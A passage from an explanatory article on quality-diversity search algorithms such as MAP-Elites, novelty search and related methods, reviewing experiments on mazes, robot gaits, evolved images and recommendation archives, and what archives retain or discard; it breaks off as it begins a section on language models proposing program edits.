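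At α = 0, the thresholds never change, so the algorithm ranks candidates by score alone and the archive does not affect the search. At α = 1, the search gets full credit only the first time it finds a good solution in a cell. Values in between let the search stay in a good region for a while before moving on.

CMA-MAE's thresholds also help when every candidate has the same score, as when a robot fails a task on every attempt. CMA-ME receives no further signal once it has filled the nearby cells. CMA-MAE sets lower thresholds for cells it has visited less often, so its search moves towards them.

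A soft threshold can let a worse candidate replace a better one. With α at 0.5, the threshold is 50 after the first candidate, so a later candidate that scores 60 would replace it. Tjanaka and colleagues therefore note in *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) that programmers must store the best solutions separately.

### Several objectives in one cell

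The designer could have saved design E by making deck width a second objective. Multi-objective MAP-Elites stores a Pareto front in each cell, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate in the cell beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Suppose D scores 72 for cheapness and 40 for deck width, while E scores 71 and 65. D is better on cheapness and E is better on deck width, so the cell keeps both. A new design scoring 70 and 60 would be discarded, because E scores higher on both.

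Researchers measure a front by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the region that the front's candidates beat, measured from a reference point such as (0, 0). D alone beats an area of 72 × 40 = 2,880. Adding E increases this by 71 × 25 = 1,775, to 4,655. The sum of the hypervolumes over all cells replaces the QD-score.

These methods used to need a grid, but Janmohamed and Cully extended them to unstructured archives by comparing each candidate only with those nearby. This doubled the summed hypervolume on some robotic tasks. The designer would still have to realise that deck width mattered before she could use it as an objective.

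### Learning what counts as different

Good descriptors can be hard to name for a robot's movements, let alone for a picture. Early attempts to learn descriptors used a fixed set of examples. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) describes one in which a neural network learned to compress images of handwritten digits into a few numbers. Those numbers then served as descriptors for a robot arm that learned to draw digits.

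AURORA, a later method, trains its network on data that the search produces. New candidates can vary in ways that earlier ones didn't, so AURORA retrains the network during the search. Each retraining changes the descriptors of everything in the archive, so the algorithm empties the archive and inserts the candidates again. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis have the network learn the grid as well.

A network trained this way picks out whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what people care about. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, propose a method called QDHF, which learns descriptors from judgements of similarity. A person looks at a reference candidate and two others, and says which of the two is more like the reference. The method then adjusts the descriptors to reduce

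max(0, m + distance to the similar one − distance to the other).

Suppose the margin m is 1, the similar candidate is 2 units from the reference and the other is 2.5 units away. The result is 0.5, so training moves the similar candidate closer to the reference and the other further away. Once the difference between the two distances reaches 1, the result is zero and this judgement has no further effect. QDHF collects new judgements during the search because descriptors learned from poor early candidates may not suit the better ones that come later.

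Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a simulated robot arm and a maze, where the natural descriptor is the final position of the arm or robot. A program that knew the true positions made the similarity judgements, so these tests don't show how well the method works when human judgements are inconsistent. The researchers measured QD-scores on a grid of true positions, both for all the solutions each search had found and for those in its final archive.

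| Source of descriptors | Arm, everything found | Arm, final archive | Maze, everything found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best of four versions | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

QDHF's searches found nearly as much as searches that used the true positions, but its archives kept less of what they found. On the arm task, the solutions it found covered 77% of the true cells, but the ones it kept covered only 60%. In the maze, it kept only about half of the QD-score it had found, no better than AURORA. The learned descriptors probably put some solutions with different positions in the same cell, which can keep only one.

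The researchers also used QDHF to generate images from text prompts, with a model trained on human similarity judgements judging how alike the images were. The comparison method generated the same number of images and kept those that best matched the prompt. In a blind study with 50 people, 67% of responses rated QDHF's images as more diverse and 25% rated the other set as more diverse. Participants also preferred QDHF's images overall, by 58% to 32%. An automatic measure also gave QDHF's images a higher diversity score, but this is weaker evidence because the score came from the same model that had supplied the similarity judgements.

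### What researchers have proved

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, prove that an archive can help a search find a single good solution. They compare MAP-Elites with the (μ+1)-EA, which changes candidates in the same way and has a population as large as the number of cells in the archive. In MAP-Elites a new candidate competes only within its own cell, while in the (μ+1)-EA it replaces the worst member of the whole population if it is better than that member.

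The first class of problems involves choosing at most k items out of n when extra items bring diminishing returns. For example, a new sensor adds less coverage when other sensors already cover part of its area. With the number of items chosen as the descriptor, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and the expected number of evaluations this takes grows no faster than n²(log n + k). If returns diminish only approximately, the guarantee weakens to 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how close the problem is to true diminishing returns. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

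The proof follows MAP-Elites from cell to cell, starting with the empty set, which the algorithm reaches by removing items. For any set with fewer than k items, diminishing returns ensure that adding some single item closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible value. The resulting set goes into the next cell unless that cell already holds one at least as good. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap remains, which is less than 1/e. Each addition takes at most about e·n(n+1) attempts on average, because the algorithm has to pick the right elite and then change only the right item.

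The (μ+1)-EA can get stuck on the same kind of problem. For example, an engineer might be able to monitor 102 sites in a network with 102 hubs and 198 branches, where every hub has a link to every branch. Monitoring all the hubs covers all 20,196 links, while monitoring 102 branches covers only 10,404. Replacing those branches with hubs one at a time reduces the total at first, and it doesn't pass 10,404 until the seventh swap. If every solution in the population monitors only branches, the algorithm needs to make at least seven swaps in a single step to improve. MAP-Elites can avoid this problem by building up from small sets. The best single site is a hub, the best pair is two hubs, and so on up to all 102.

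The second class is set cover, where each set has a weight and the task is to find the collection with the lowest total weight that contains all m elements. With the number of elements covered as the descriptor, MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, or about four times for 20 elements, again in polynomial expected time. In Qian and colleagues' counterexample for the (μ+1)-EA, one set covers all 20 elements and has a weight of 2,097,152, while 20 other sets cover one element each and have a weight of 1 each. If every solution in the population consists of the heavy set alone, the population can improve only by dropping that set and adding the other 20 in a single mutation, which takes about 6 × 10²⁷ attempts on average.

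Qian and colleagues prove that the (μ+1)-EA's expected time is exponential on both examples, but a few extremely long runs can make an average high. In the 20-element case, they count only runs that start with one copy of the expensive solution and then immediately fill the population with it. Such runs have a probability of about 1 in 10²², but escaping takes so long that multiplying the two still adds about 640,000 attempts to the average.

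The proof therefore doesn't show that a typical run is slow. A typical run probably is slow in this example, because any collection that includes the expensive set covers everything and so outranks every incomplete collection of cheap sets. The (μ+1)-EA soon loses the incomplete collections, while MAP-Elites keeps them in other cells and can build on them.

The descriptors in these proofs also suit the problems unusually well. They let MAP-Elites behave like a greedy algorithm, which adds the best available item at each step and has the same guarantees without an archive. Qian and colleagues note that the known results for MAP-Elites match those for GSEMO, an existing multi-objective algorithm. The theorems therefore show an advantage over only one kind of population.

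They also concern only the best solution found, not the archive's variety. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, but Qian and colleagues leave proving that advantage to future work.

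## What have archives kept in mazes, games and robots that objective search lost?

Experiments illustrate better than the proofs about MAP-Elites how variety helps when nobody knows the route in advance. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary evolution in two simulated mazes, both with dead ends close to the exit. The search evolved the small neural network that steered each robot. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, another for finishing somewhere new, and a third scored them at random. The settings were otherwise the same, with 40 runs of each version in each maze and at most 250,000 robots per run.

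| What the search rewarded | Easier maze, successful runs | Easier maze, average robots tried | Harder maze, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than scoring robots at random.

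Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. Every new spot outside counted as novel, although reaching it did not help a robot learn the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and search using the distance score solved it in 2. *Abandoning Objectives* reports no maze in which novelty search did worse than the distance score. But *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that when many behaviours are possible, novelty search can spend most of its effort searching regions with no good solution.

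A detailed description of behaviour doesn't necessarily cause this problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which gave 400 numbers to compare, and novelty search still solved the original maze about as quickly. A crude description worked too. When they divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. With 16 squares, it needed about 117,000 robots on average, three times the usual number.

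When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 runs out of 40 instead of 39. Under this description, a robot in a dead end two metres from the exit looks the same as one two metres away on the open side of the wall. The search algorithm didn't change, so the drop came from the poorer description. Lehman and Stanley consider their main comparison fair because both scores depend on where the robot finishes. But much of novelty search's advantage seems to come from using the robot's position, which has two coordinates and so holds more information than a single distance.

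The archive could be small. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 behaviours and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the harder maze in all 40 runs.

They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search walked 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the distance search's runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search again had more information, since it recorded the robot's position every second. Lehman and Stanley argue that the distance score couldn't have used the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking.

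Novelty search is not necessarily the better method in general, because it doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. In a replication of the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with the objective found more exact ones.

### Finding the way out and then losing it

A search can also find a solution and fail to keep it. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, measured how often this happens. They generated 100 mazes on a six-by-six grid and ran each method six times on each maze. One method, an evolution strategy, repeatedly adjusted a population of five networks towards higher reward. It found a way out in 60% of the trials, but in 42% of all trials it later moved to a network that couldn't solve the maze, so it returned a working network in only 17.7%.

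MAP-Elites returned a solution in about 87% of trials. It can't lose a solution once it has one, because solving the maze earns the maximum score, which no later candidate can beat.

The evolution strategy could have prevented that kind of loss without a diverse archive, by saving its best network so far. It would then have returned a solution in 60% of trials. A diverse archive could account only for the remaining 27 points, which come from trials where the evolution strategy never found a way out. Even that difference may have another cause, because the two methods also generate new candidates differently.

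Rewarding novelty added little without a large store of candidates. When Feiden and Garcke ran the evolution strategy with novelty as its only reward, it found a way out in 64% of trials and returned a working network in 20%. Starting from many different networks may therefore matter more than rewarding new behaviour.

But a larger archive wasn't better. The most successful method, Voronoi-Elites, held only 72 networks. When it had too many, it deleted the lower-scoring of the two that behaved most alike. Every 20 generations it cut the archive to 20 networks the same way, then let it grow again. When it described each network's behaviour by the robot's final position, it returned a solution in 94% of trials. MAP-Elites, with the same descriptor and 2,304 cells, succeeded in 87%.

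The QD-score didn't predict which archives would help solve mazes. MAP-Elites had its lowest QD-score with final position as the descriptor and its highest with direction of movement, yet it solved the same share of mazes with both. Feiden and Garcke suggest that researchers usually judge these algorithms by QD-score and so may be overlooking how well the algorithms explore.

### Pictures that nobody was aiming for

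Anyone looking at a map of a maze can see why a robot might have to move away from the exit to reach it. Useful intermediate steps towards a picture are harder to recognise. On the website Picbreeder, visitors breed images by selecting the ones they find most appealing from a small set, and a program produces variations on them. Visitors can publish the results, and others can continue from any published picture. The site therefore works like an archive that people fill according to taste.

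In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six of these pictures and tried to breed them again with the same algorithm, but this time a program selected the images that most resembled the target picture. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

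| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

Each failed attempt to evolve the Skull image went through about 4.5 million images. On Picbreeder, the line of images that led to it took 74 generations, or about 1,100 images. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which a search that rewards resemblance to a skull would not favour.

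Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would make matters worse, since it would penalise those ancestors more heavily. To check that their measure could guide a search, they supplied the right network structure for the simplest picture, so that evolution only had to adjust five connection strengths, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

Even the successful runs produced larger networks, averaging 26 connections compared with 7 in the network behind the original Crescent. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the search added small pieces wherever they improved the match, instead of finding a simple rule for the whole picture. They expect such networks to be harder to build on later.

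But Woolley and Stanley chose their target pictures after Picbreeder's visitors had already found them. Nobody opened the site intending to breed the Skull, and Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that a person who tried to breed it again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. Similarly, anyone who deals thirteen cards gets some hand, but could deal for years without getting the same one again. The experiment shows that resemblance to a target is a poor guide when searching for complex pictures, but it doesn't show that a search without a goal would reach a picture chosen in advance.

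Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, ran a more direct test. They set pictures bred by users as targets for both a quality-diversity search and an objective-based one, and report that the quality-diversity search matched them far better. They attribute the better matches to competition within each kind of picture. In the Skull's case, a picture of a dish would compete only with similar shapes, even if other pictures looked much more like a skull. The result largely answers the hindsight objection, because the targets were fixed beforehand.

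### Returning to saved places

Go-Explore, the subject of Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues' 2021 paper *First return, then explore*, is best known for its results on difficult video games. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a paper on a related method, describes Go-Explore as keeping an archive of stepping stones that differ in interesting ways. Go-Explore returns to these stepping stones, explores from them and stores any new ones it finds, repeating the process until it has a good enough solution.

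Returning to a saved point can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a game has ten obstacles in a row, and a player pressing buttons at random gets past each one 10% of the time. If the player has to start again after every failure, finishing the game takes ten billion attempts on average. If the player saves the game after each obstacle and always continues from the latest save, it takes about 100. Choosing among the saves at random still takes only about 550, because even at the last obstacle the player picks the latest save one time in ten.

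In this game a search needs only one save. Older saves become useful if the player can make an irreversible mistake, such as spending the only key on the wrong door. A search that had stored only its furthest point would then be stuck, while one with earlier saves could return to a point where it still had the key.

The calculation also assumes that the player can always return to a save. A simulator can often restore an earlier state exactly, but a physical robot would have to retrace its steps. If it got past each obstacle 90% of the time, it would get back past nine of them in about 39% of attempts, and the advantage over starting again would shrink.

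### A robot with a damaged leg

In all these experiments, the alternatives were useful as a route to one goal. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues instead stored many ways of walking so that a six-legged robot could switch to another after an injury. Gaier's *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* (2020) describes a collection of gaits that let such a robot move forward on any combination of its legs. If a leg was damaged, the robot could recover quickly because it already had gaits that didn't depend on that leg.

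Suppose a robot's fastest gait uses all six legs and moves at 30 centimetres a second, while another hardly uses the left front leg and moves at 20. The first is better while the robot is intact, so a search for speed keeps it and drops the second. If the left front leg then breaks, the first gait slows to 5 centimetres a second and the second to 18. The score was accurate before and after the injury, but the injury changed which gait was better. The bridge designer had the same problem when the port asked for more clearance.

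The archive kept the slower gait because it distinguished gaits by how they used the legs. If it had distinguished them only by the height of the robot's body, it might have kept only the faster one. The researchers didn't have to predict which leg would break, but they did need a descriptor that separated gaits by differences that would matter after a leg broke. If the descriptor records only whether each leg is in use, the archive has just 64 combinations to cover. A fault unrelated to the legs, such as a failing battery, might have made a different set of gaits valuable.

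The robot could instead search for a new gait after the injury, but this would take time. Gaier says producing the collection took twenty million trials in a simulator. At five seconds each, they would take a real robot more than three years of continuous walking. A search for one good gait would need far fewer trials, but it would have to run on a damaged robot or in a simulator that reproduced the damage.

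Gaier considers twenty million trials reasonable for a collection that researchers compute only once. But that many are unrealistic for something like an aircraft wing, where one simulation can take hours or days. His method replaces most simulations with quick predictions from a model trained on designs already tested. On standard aerodynamics problems, it found hundreds of different designs, about as good as the one an ordinary optimiser found with the same number of simulations. A large archive therefore does not always require many more simulations than a single answer, at least when the designs are predictable enough for the model to learn from them.

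### The archive or the richer score

Most of these comparisons are between a search that uses detailed information about its candidates and one that uses only a single number. Qian and colleagues list many more experiments in which quality-diversity found a better top solution than its rivals, including work on virtual creatures, soft robots and tasks with rare rewards. Those rivals were also traditional searches for one best solution.

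Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, argue that comparing archives with single-objective search is unfair. A single score combines several facts about a candidate and hides how well it did on each, while descriptors give the archive those facts separately. They think archives should be compared with a multi-objective search that receives the same facts, and they found few studies that had done this. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) came close. It compared three methods, including a multi-objective search, and quality-diversity found the best walking robot. But Boldi and Spector point out that the multi-objective search received diversity as one combined number, while the archive could use each feature separately.

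The paper proposes a fairer test but does not run it. A neural network first learns to summarise candidates' behaviour in a few features. The archive uses these features as descriptors, while the rival search uses them as objectives, each weighted by how much it contributes to the overall score. Researchers then compare the two methods only on the original goal.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, ran experiments with a method called lexicase selection. To choose each parent, lexicase selection puts the objectives in a new random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one is left. Because the order changes, different candidates can become parents.

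Suppose one robot is stuck in the maze's dead end, two metres directly below the exit. Another has started along the real route and is level with the exit but 10 metres away horizontally. A search based only on total distance always selects the stuck robot. Lexicase selection picks the stuck robot when horizontal distance comes first and the other robot when vertical distance comes first. Each becomes a parent about half the time, and the search never has to store the second robot in an archive.

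Boldi and colleagues broke each task's overall score into many smaller objectives and compared this approach with MAP-Elites on discrete optimisation and reinforcement learning problems. Their method did better on the deceptive problems. It was also competitive on coverage and QD-score, although it wasn't designed to maximise either. Different ways of dividing the score gave similar results. On problems without deception, MAP-Elites and related methods generally explored more widely, but they were no better at improving the solutions they found.

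A separate archive is therefore not always necessary for escaping a dead end. The results from Lehman and Stanley's maze also support this, since successes fell from 39 to 11 when their archive had only the distance score to work with. But lexicase selection also keeps a varied population, so these results don't show that variety is unimportant. Richer scoring may have helped by leading the search to keep different candidates.

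Lexicase selection can also miss stepping stones that an archive would keep. If the robot on the real route had stopped 3 metres above the exit instead of level with it, the stuck robot would have beaten it on both objectives. Lexicase selection would then never have chosen the robot on the real route unless another objective, such as distance travelled, favoured it. MAP-Elites would have kept that robot as long as it finished in a cell of its own.

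The difference arises because a descriptor, unlike an objective, has no preferred direction. Gaier gives the example of a flapping-wing aircraft whose designers want movements for every speed from hovering to full flight. An objective can only reward going faster or slower, while an archive can keep a good movement for each speed.

This matters most for the damaged robot. While all six legs work, relying on a leg probably increases the robot's speed or has no effect on it. In Boldi and Spector's scheme, the objective for that leg would then either reward gaits that used it more or carry no weight. In both cases, nothing in the search would favour keeping a gait that spares the leg, even though the robot will need one if the leg breaks.

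## What does an archive still discard?

MAP-Elites can keep a gait that spares a broken leg only until it finds a higher-scoring gait for the same cell. It can therefore discard a valuable trait that neither the score nor the descriptors measure, which is how the bridge designer lost a deck wide enough for trams.

Some traits that the archive doesn't record will survive by luck. But a trait that tends to lower the score will become rarer in every cell, because each cell keeps only its highest-scoring candidate. Similarly, the cheapest bridge tends to rust because protecting it from rust costs more.

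### How hard each cell selects

Suppose the designer generates a million bridge designs, and the archive sorts them evenly into 1,000 cells by features unrelated to cost or rust. Designs are scored on cheapness, which has a correlation of −0.5 with rust resistance in every cell. The archive keeps the top-scoring design in each cell, so each elite is the cheapest of 1,000 designs. The table compares this archive with three other sets she could keep, in standard deviations from the average design.

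| What she keeps | Average cheapness | Average rust resistance | Best rust resistance in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest design overall | 4.86 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1,000 elites, one per cell | 3.24 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| The 1,000 cheapest, ignoring cells | 3.37 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 designs chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

The archive selects against rust resistance less strongly, but it does so in every cell. An average elite loses 1.6 standard deviations of rust resistance instead of 2.4, and only about 33 of the 1,000 elites would resist rust better than the average design. The cells preserve almost none of this resistance, since taking the 1,000 cheapest designs without using cells would preserve about as much. The cells add variety only in the features that the designer chose as descriptors.

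These figures come from a simple model that assumes bell curves, independent designs, equally full cells and the same correlation in each cell. MAP-Elites breeds new designs from its elites, so a real search would break most of these assumptions. Selection is weaker in a cell that the search rarely reaches. The cheapest of ten designs is about 1.5 standard deviations cheaper than average, and its rust resistance is only 0.8 standard deviations below average. A longer search selects more strongly. After a billion designs, each elite would be the cheapest of a million, and the average elite would rust as badly as the single winner in the table.

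### Descriptors as a second proxy

Descriptors are a proxy for the differences that people will care about later, just as the objective is a proxy for true value. With poorly chosen descriptors, the archive can lose those differences. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) warn in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* that such descriptors can also stop the search from finding good candidates at all.

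*Quality Diversity* (2016) calls a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new values of it tends to lead to better candidates. A robot's final position in a maze is aligned, because a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. The number of legs on a virtual creature is unaligned, because trying new numbers doesn't naturally lead to better walking. Most applications published by then had used unaligned descriptors, since those often describe the variety people want.

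The researchers compared 15 search methods in three mazes, each with several routes to the exit. They ran every method 20 times per maze, for 900 runs in all. Some methods described a robot by its final position. Others recorded whether it mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of its run, which gives 1,024 combinations. A third group used both.

In the two harder mazes, every method that used direction alone made less progress than an ordinary search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hardest maze, only one of those methods found any solutions, and it found two across its 20 runs. Every method that used final position, alone or with direction, did better than the ordinary search.

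Feiden and Garcke found no such difference between MAP-Elites runs that used direction of movement and runs that used final position, possibly because their mazes were easier. In the easiest of the three mazes in *Quality Diversity*, all 15 methods found the exit in every run.

Even in that maze, a full archive could score poorly. Most runs of MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor had a QD-score above 950,000, out of a possible 1,024,000. Three runs filled all 1,024 cells but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Many of their elites just drove around inside the first dead end, facing different ways.

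Rewarding robots for facing different directions isn't always the best way to get that variety. In the hardest maze, searches guided by final position produced better collections of robots facing different ways than searches guided by direction alone. Using both position and direction worked well in all three mazes. The most consistent method used both to guide exploration, but made robots compete on quality only with others that had faced similar ways. It made less progress through the hardest maze than the best methods using position alone, but it collected a variety of directions more quickly.

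That remedy requires the designer to know at least one aligned descriptor. The study suggests testing a proposed descriptor by running novelty search with it and seeing whether that does better than following the score.

### More descriptors, larger cells

The designer could try to protect more traits by making each one a descriptor. But six descriptors with ten intervals each would give her a million cells, as many as she has designs. Few designs would then compete on price, and the archive would fill with expensive bridges. If she instead limited the archive to 10,000 cells, ten descriptors could have only about 2.5 intervals each, and bridges with quite different rust resistance would again compete for the same cell.

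Extra descriptors can also make the search stall. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to distortion, where a large share of the possible candidates have nearly the same descriptors. In one test with ten descriptors, CMA-MAE generated 540 candidates at a time, and eventually each batch landed in only about 30 cells. CMA-MAE uses one acceptance threshold for a whole cell, so if two candidates in the same cell have equal scores, it can't favour the one closer to unexplored territory.

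Discount Model Search replaces those thresholds with a neural network that estimates a threshold for every point in descriptor space. Two candidates in the same cell can then have different thresholds, and the search can move towards the lower one. After each round, the network trains on the new candidates, with their thresholds raised by CMA-MAE's rule. It also trains on a sample of empty cells, whose thresholds stay at the minimum. Without these empty cells, the network gave high, arbitrary thresholds to places the search had never visited.

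Tjanaka and colleagues tested the method on problems designed to have strong distortion. The table gives the share of cells each search filled, averaged over 20 runs, when candidates were scored with a bowl-shaped function. Density Descent Search ignores the score and looks only for sparsely filled regions.

| Number of descriptors | Discount Model Search | CMA-MAE | Density Descent Search | MAP-Elites |
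|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 71% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% | 60% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 9% | 84% | 36% |
| 50 | 87% | 24% | 74% | 41% |

Discount Model Search filled most of the cells in every case, including the ten-descriptor problem where CMA-MAE and MAP-Elites filled almost none. The number of descriptors alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since MAP-Elites filled far more cells with 50 descriptors than with ten. Discount Model Search had a much smaller advantage on a simulated robot arm with two descriptors, filling 80% of the cells compared with 79% for CMA-MAE. Training the network made that search about five times slower, though the extra time matters less when each candidate takes long to evaluate.

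The method also lets people define cells with examples instead of numbers. In one experiment, the researchers supplied 10,000 landscape photographs and searched for a generated hiker's face to suit each one. The method filled only 377 cells, or 3.8%, while CMA-MAE filled 1.6%. Two versions of MAP-Elites filled 5 to 7%, but they used inputs far outside the range the image generator had learned from, and their QD-scores were heavily negative.

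Discount Model Search improves how a search explores, but each archive cell still holds only one elite. If two pictures of hikers match the same mountain photograph, the archive discards the one that fits slightly less well, even if it is interesting in other ways.

### Elites that were only lucky

Noise in the score can also make an archive discard better candidates. Suppose a robot's speed varies between trials because its feet sometimes slip. One gait usually moves at 20 centimetres a second, but it reached 30 in the single trial used to score it, so the archive recorded 30. Another gait averages 25, with a standard deviation of 5. To replace the first, it has to exceed 30 in its single trial, and it will fail about 84% of the time. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), archives built this way end up holding mostly lucky candidates that perform worse than their recorded scores.

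Noise in the descriptors can put a candidate in the wrong cell. A robot that normally turns left might slip and turn right in its only trial, and so fill the cell for right turns. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the result an illusory archive and reports its results on a corrected one. To correct an archive, researchers retest every stored candidate several times, move it to the cell that matches its average descriptors, and keep the candidate with the best estimated average score in each cell. This may leave some cells empty that had looked full. Retesting 1,000 candidates 100 times each would take 100,000 extra trials.

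Correcting the archive after the search can't bring back the gait that averaged 25, because MAP-Elites has already deleted it. To keep such a gait, the search has to evaluate candidates more reliably before it discards any. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* therefore defines the goal as maximising the sum of the elites' expected (average) scores, with each elite in the cell that matches its expected descriptors.

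Testing candidates repeatedly leaves fewer trials for new ones, but it can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates had a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and its score was 2.3 too high. If a search used the same 1,000 trials to test 250 candidates four times each, the winner's true value would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and its score would be only 0.6 too high.

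Repetition removes only the errors that change from one trial to the next. If the bridge designer's cost estimate leaves out repainting, every run will leave it out.

### A growing archive with little new variety

The number of candidates in an archive is a poor guide to how much variety it holds. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, built archives of recommendations, each pairing an item from a fixed list with a written reason for choosing it. The items included companies that Disney might buy and research papers that someone might want to read. One language model wrote the reasons, and another compared each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the second model judged it to be novel, it went in. Otherwise it had to win a blind comparison with its nearest neighbour and take that neighbour's place. (For one set of tests, on children's books, real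 readers' ratings decided the comparison.)

The archives grew throughout 1,000 evaluations, but their measured diversity changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues calculated the similarity between entries from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity. They think the later entries probably gave distinct reasons within the range the archives already covered.

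The later entries may still add variety that an average distance misses. Ten points scattered at random over a square are about as far apart on average as 1,000 points, but the thousand leave much smaller gaps. Ishida and colleagues also drew a 25-by-25 map of the entries and counted the filled squares. For Disney, their full method ended with 214 recommendations and covered 26% of the map, while a simpler version ended with 85 and covered 12%, even though diversity was nearly the same (0.352 and 0.330). For a researcher at an AI start-up, the full method kept more recommendations than the simpler version (789 against 658) but covered no more of the map (45% against 46%).

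Measured diversity also depends heavily on the embedding model. In a search for likely buyers of a 3D printer, switching to another embedding model raised the diversity of the full method's archive from 0.20 to 0.47, while the archive grew only from 104 entries to 129. The figures for the second model come from a single run, but diversity rose for every method and every subject in that comparison. Ishida and colleagues conclude that diversity figures are comparable only within one embedding model.

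Some archives stay near a fixed size by design. Janmohamed and Cully describe a rule, used with learned descriptors, that increases the minimum distance between stored candidates when the archive exceeds a target size and decreases it when the archive falls short. A search that found only slight variations on one gait could therefore still fill its archive.

### Traits that nobody has measured

Learned descriptors can record only differences that appear in the data. A network that compresses drawings of bridges might separate arches from trusses, but it could not separate two grades of steel that look the same, and neither could people who judged the drawings for similarity. Visible differences can get lost too, as when QDHF's archive for the robot arm kept fewer positions than its search had found. Retraining can also bring together two candidates that were far apart under the old descriptors,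 and the archive may then discard the lower-scoring one.

Tjanaka and colleagues compare other ways to specify what should vary. A language model can judge differences that someone can describe in words, although its answers depend on the prompt and can change between runs. A set of example images can show differences that are hard to describe, but takes effort to assemble. Both still require someone to know roughly which differences matter; for example, the archive has no cell for a landscape missing from the example images.

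Making rust resistance a second objective would protect it better, because each cell's Pareto front would include its most rust-resistant design, but the archive would be larger. If the two objectives were independent, a cell that had received 1,000 designs would keep about 7.5 of them on average. A third independent objective would raise that to about 29, so an archive of 1,000 such cells would hold about 29,000 bridges. Cells would keep even more designs if the objectives conflicted, as cheapness and rust resistance do.

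Leaving part of the archive unselected could protect a trait that nobody has thought of. *Quality Diversity* tested a version of MAP-Elites with a second place in every cell, intended to keep stepping stones that strict competition would discard. A candidate that lost to the elite had a 30% chance of taking the second place, however badly it had scored. With final position as the descriptor, this version got further than standard MAP-Elites in both of the harder mazes.

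That experiment measured progress through mazes and did not test whether unrecorded traits survived. But in the model with a million bridges, the 1,000 second places would hold a nearly random sample. The most rust-resistant bridge among them would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for the best elite. The benefit would probably be smaller in a real search, where many new designs descend from elites and inherit their tendency to rust.

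## Do archives help when language models search for programs, and do exploits enter them?

A second place in each cell can preserve an unusual candidate only if the search produces one. MAP-Elites makes new candidates by randomly changing existing ones, which suits lists of numbers but not programs, because most random edits break a program. A language model can instead read the program and propose a sensible edit, and several recent systems combine such edits with an archive.

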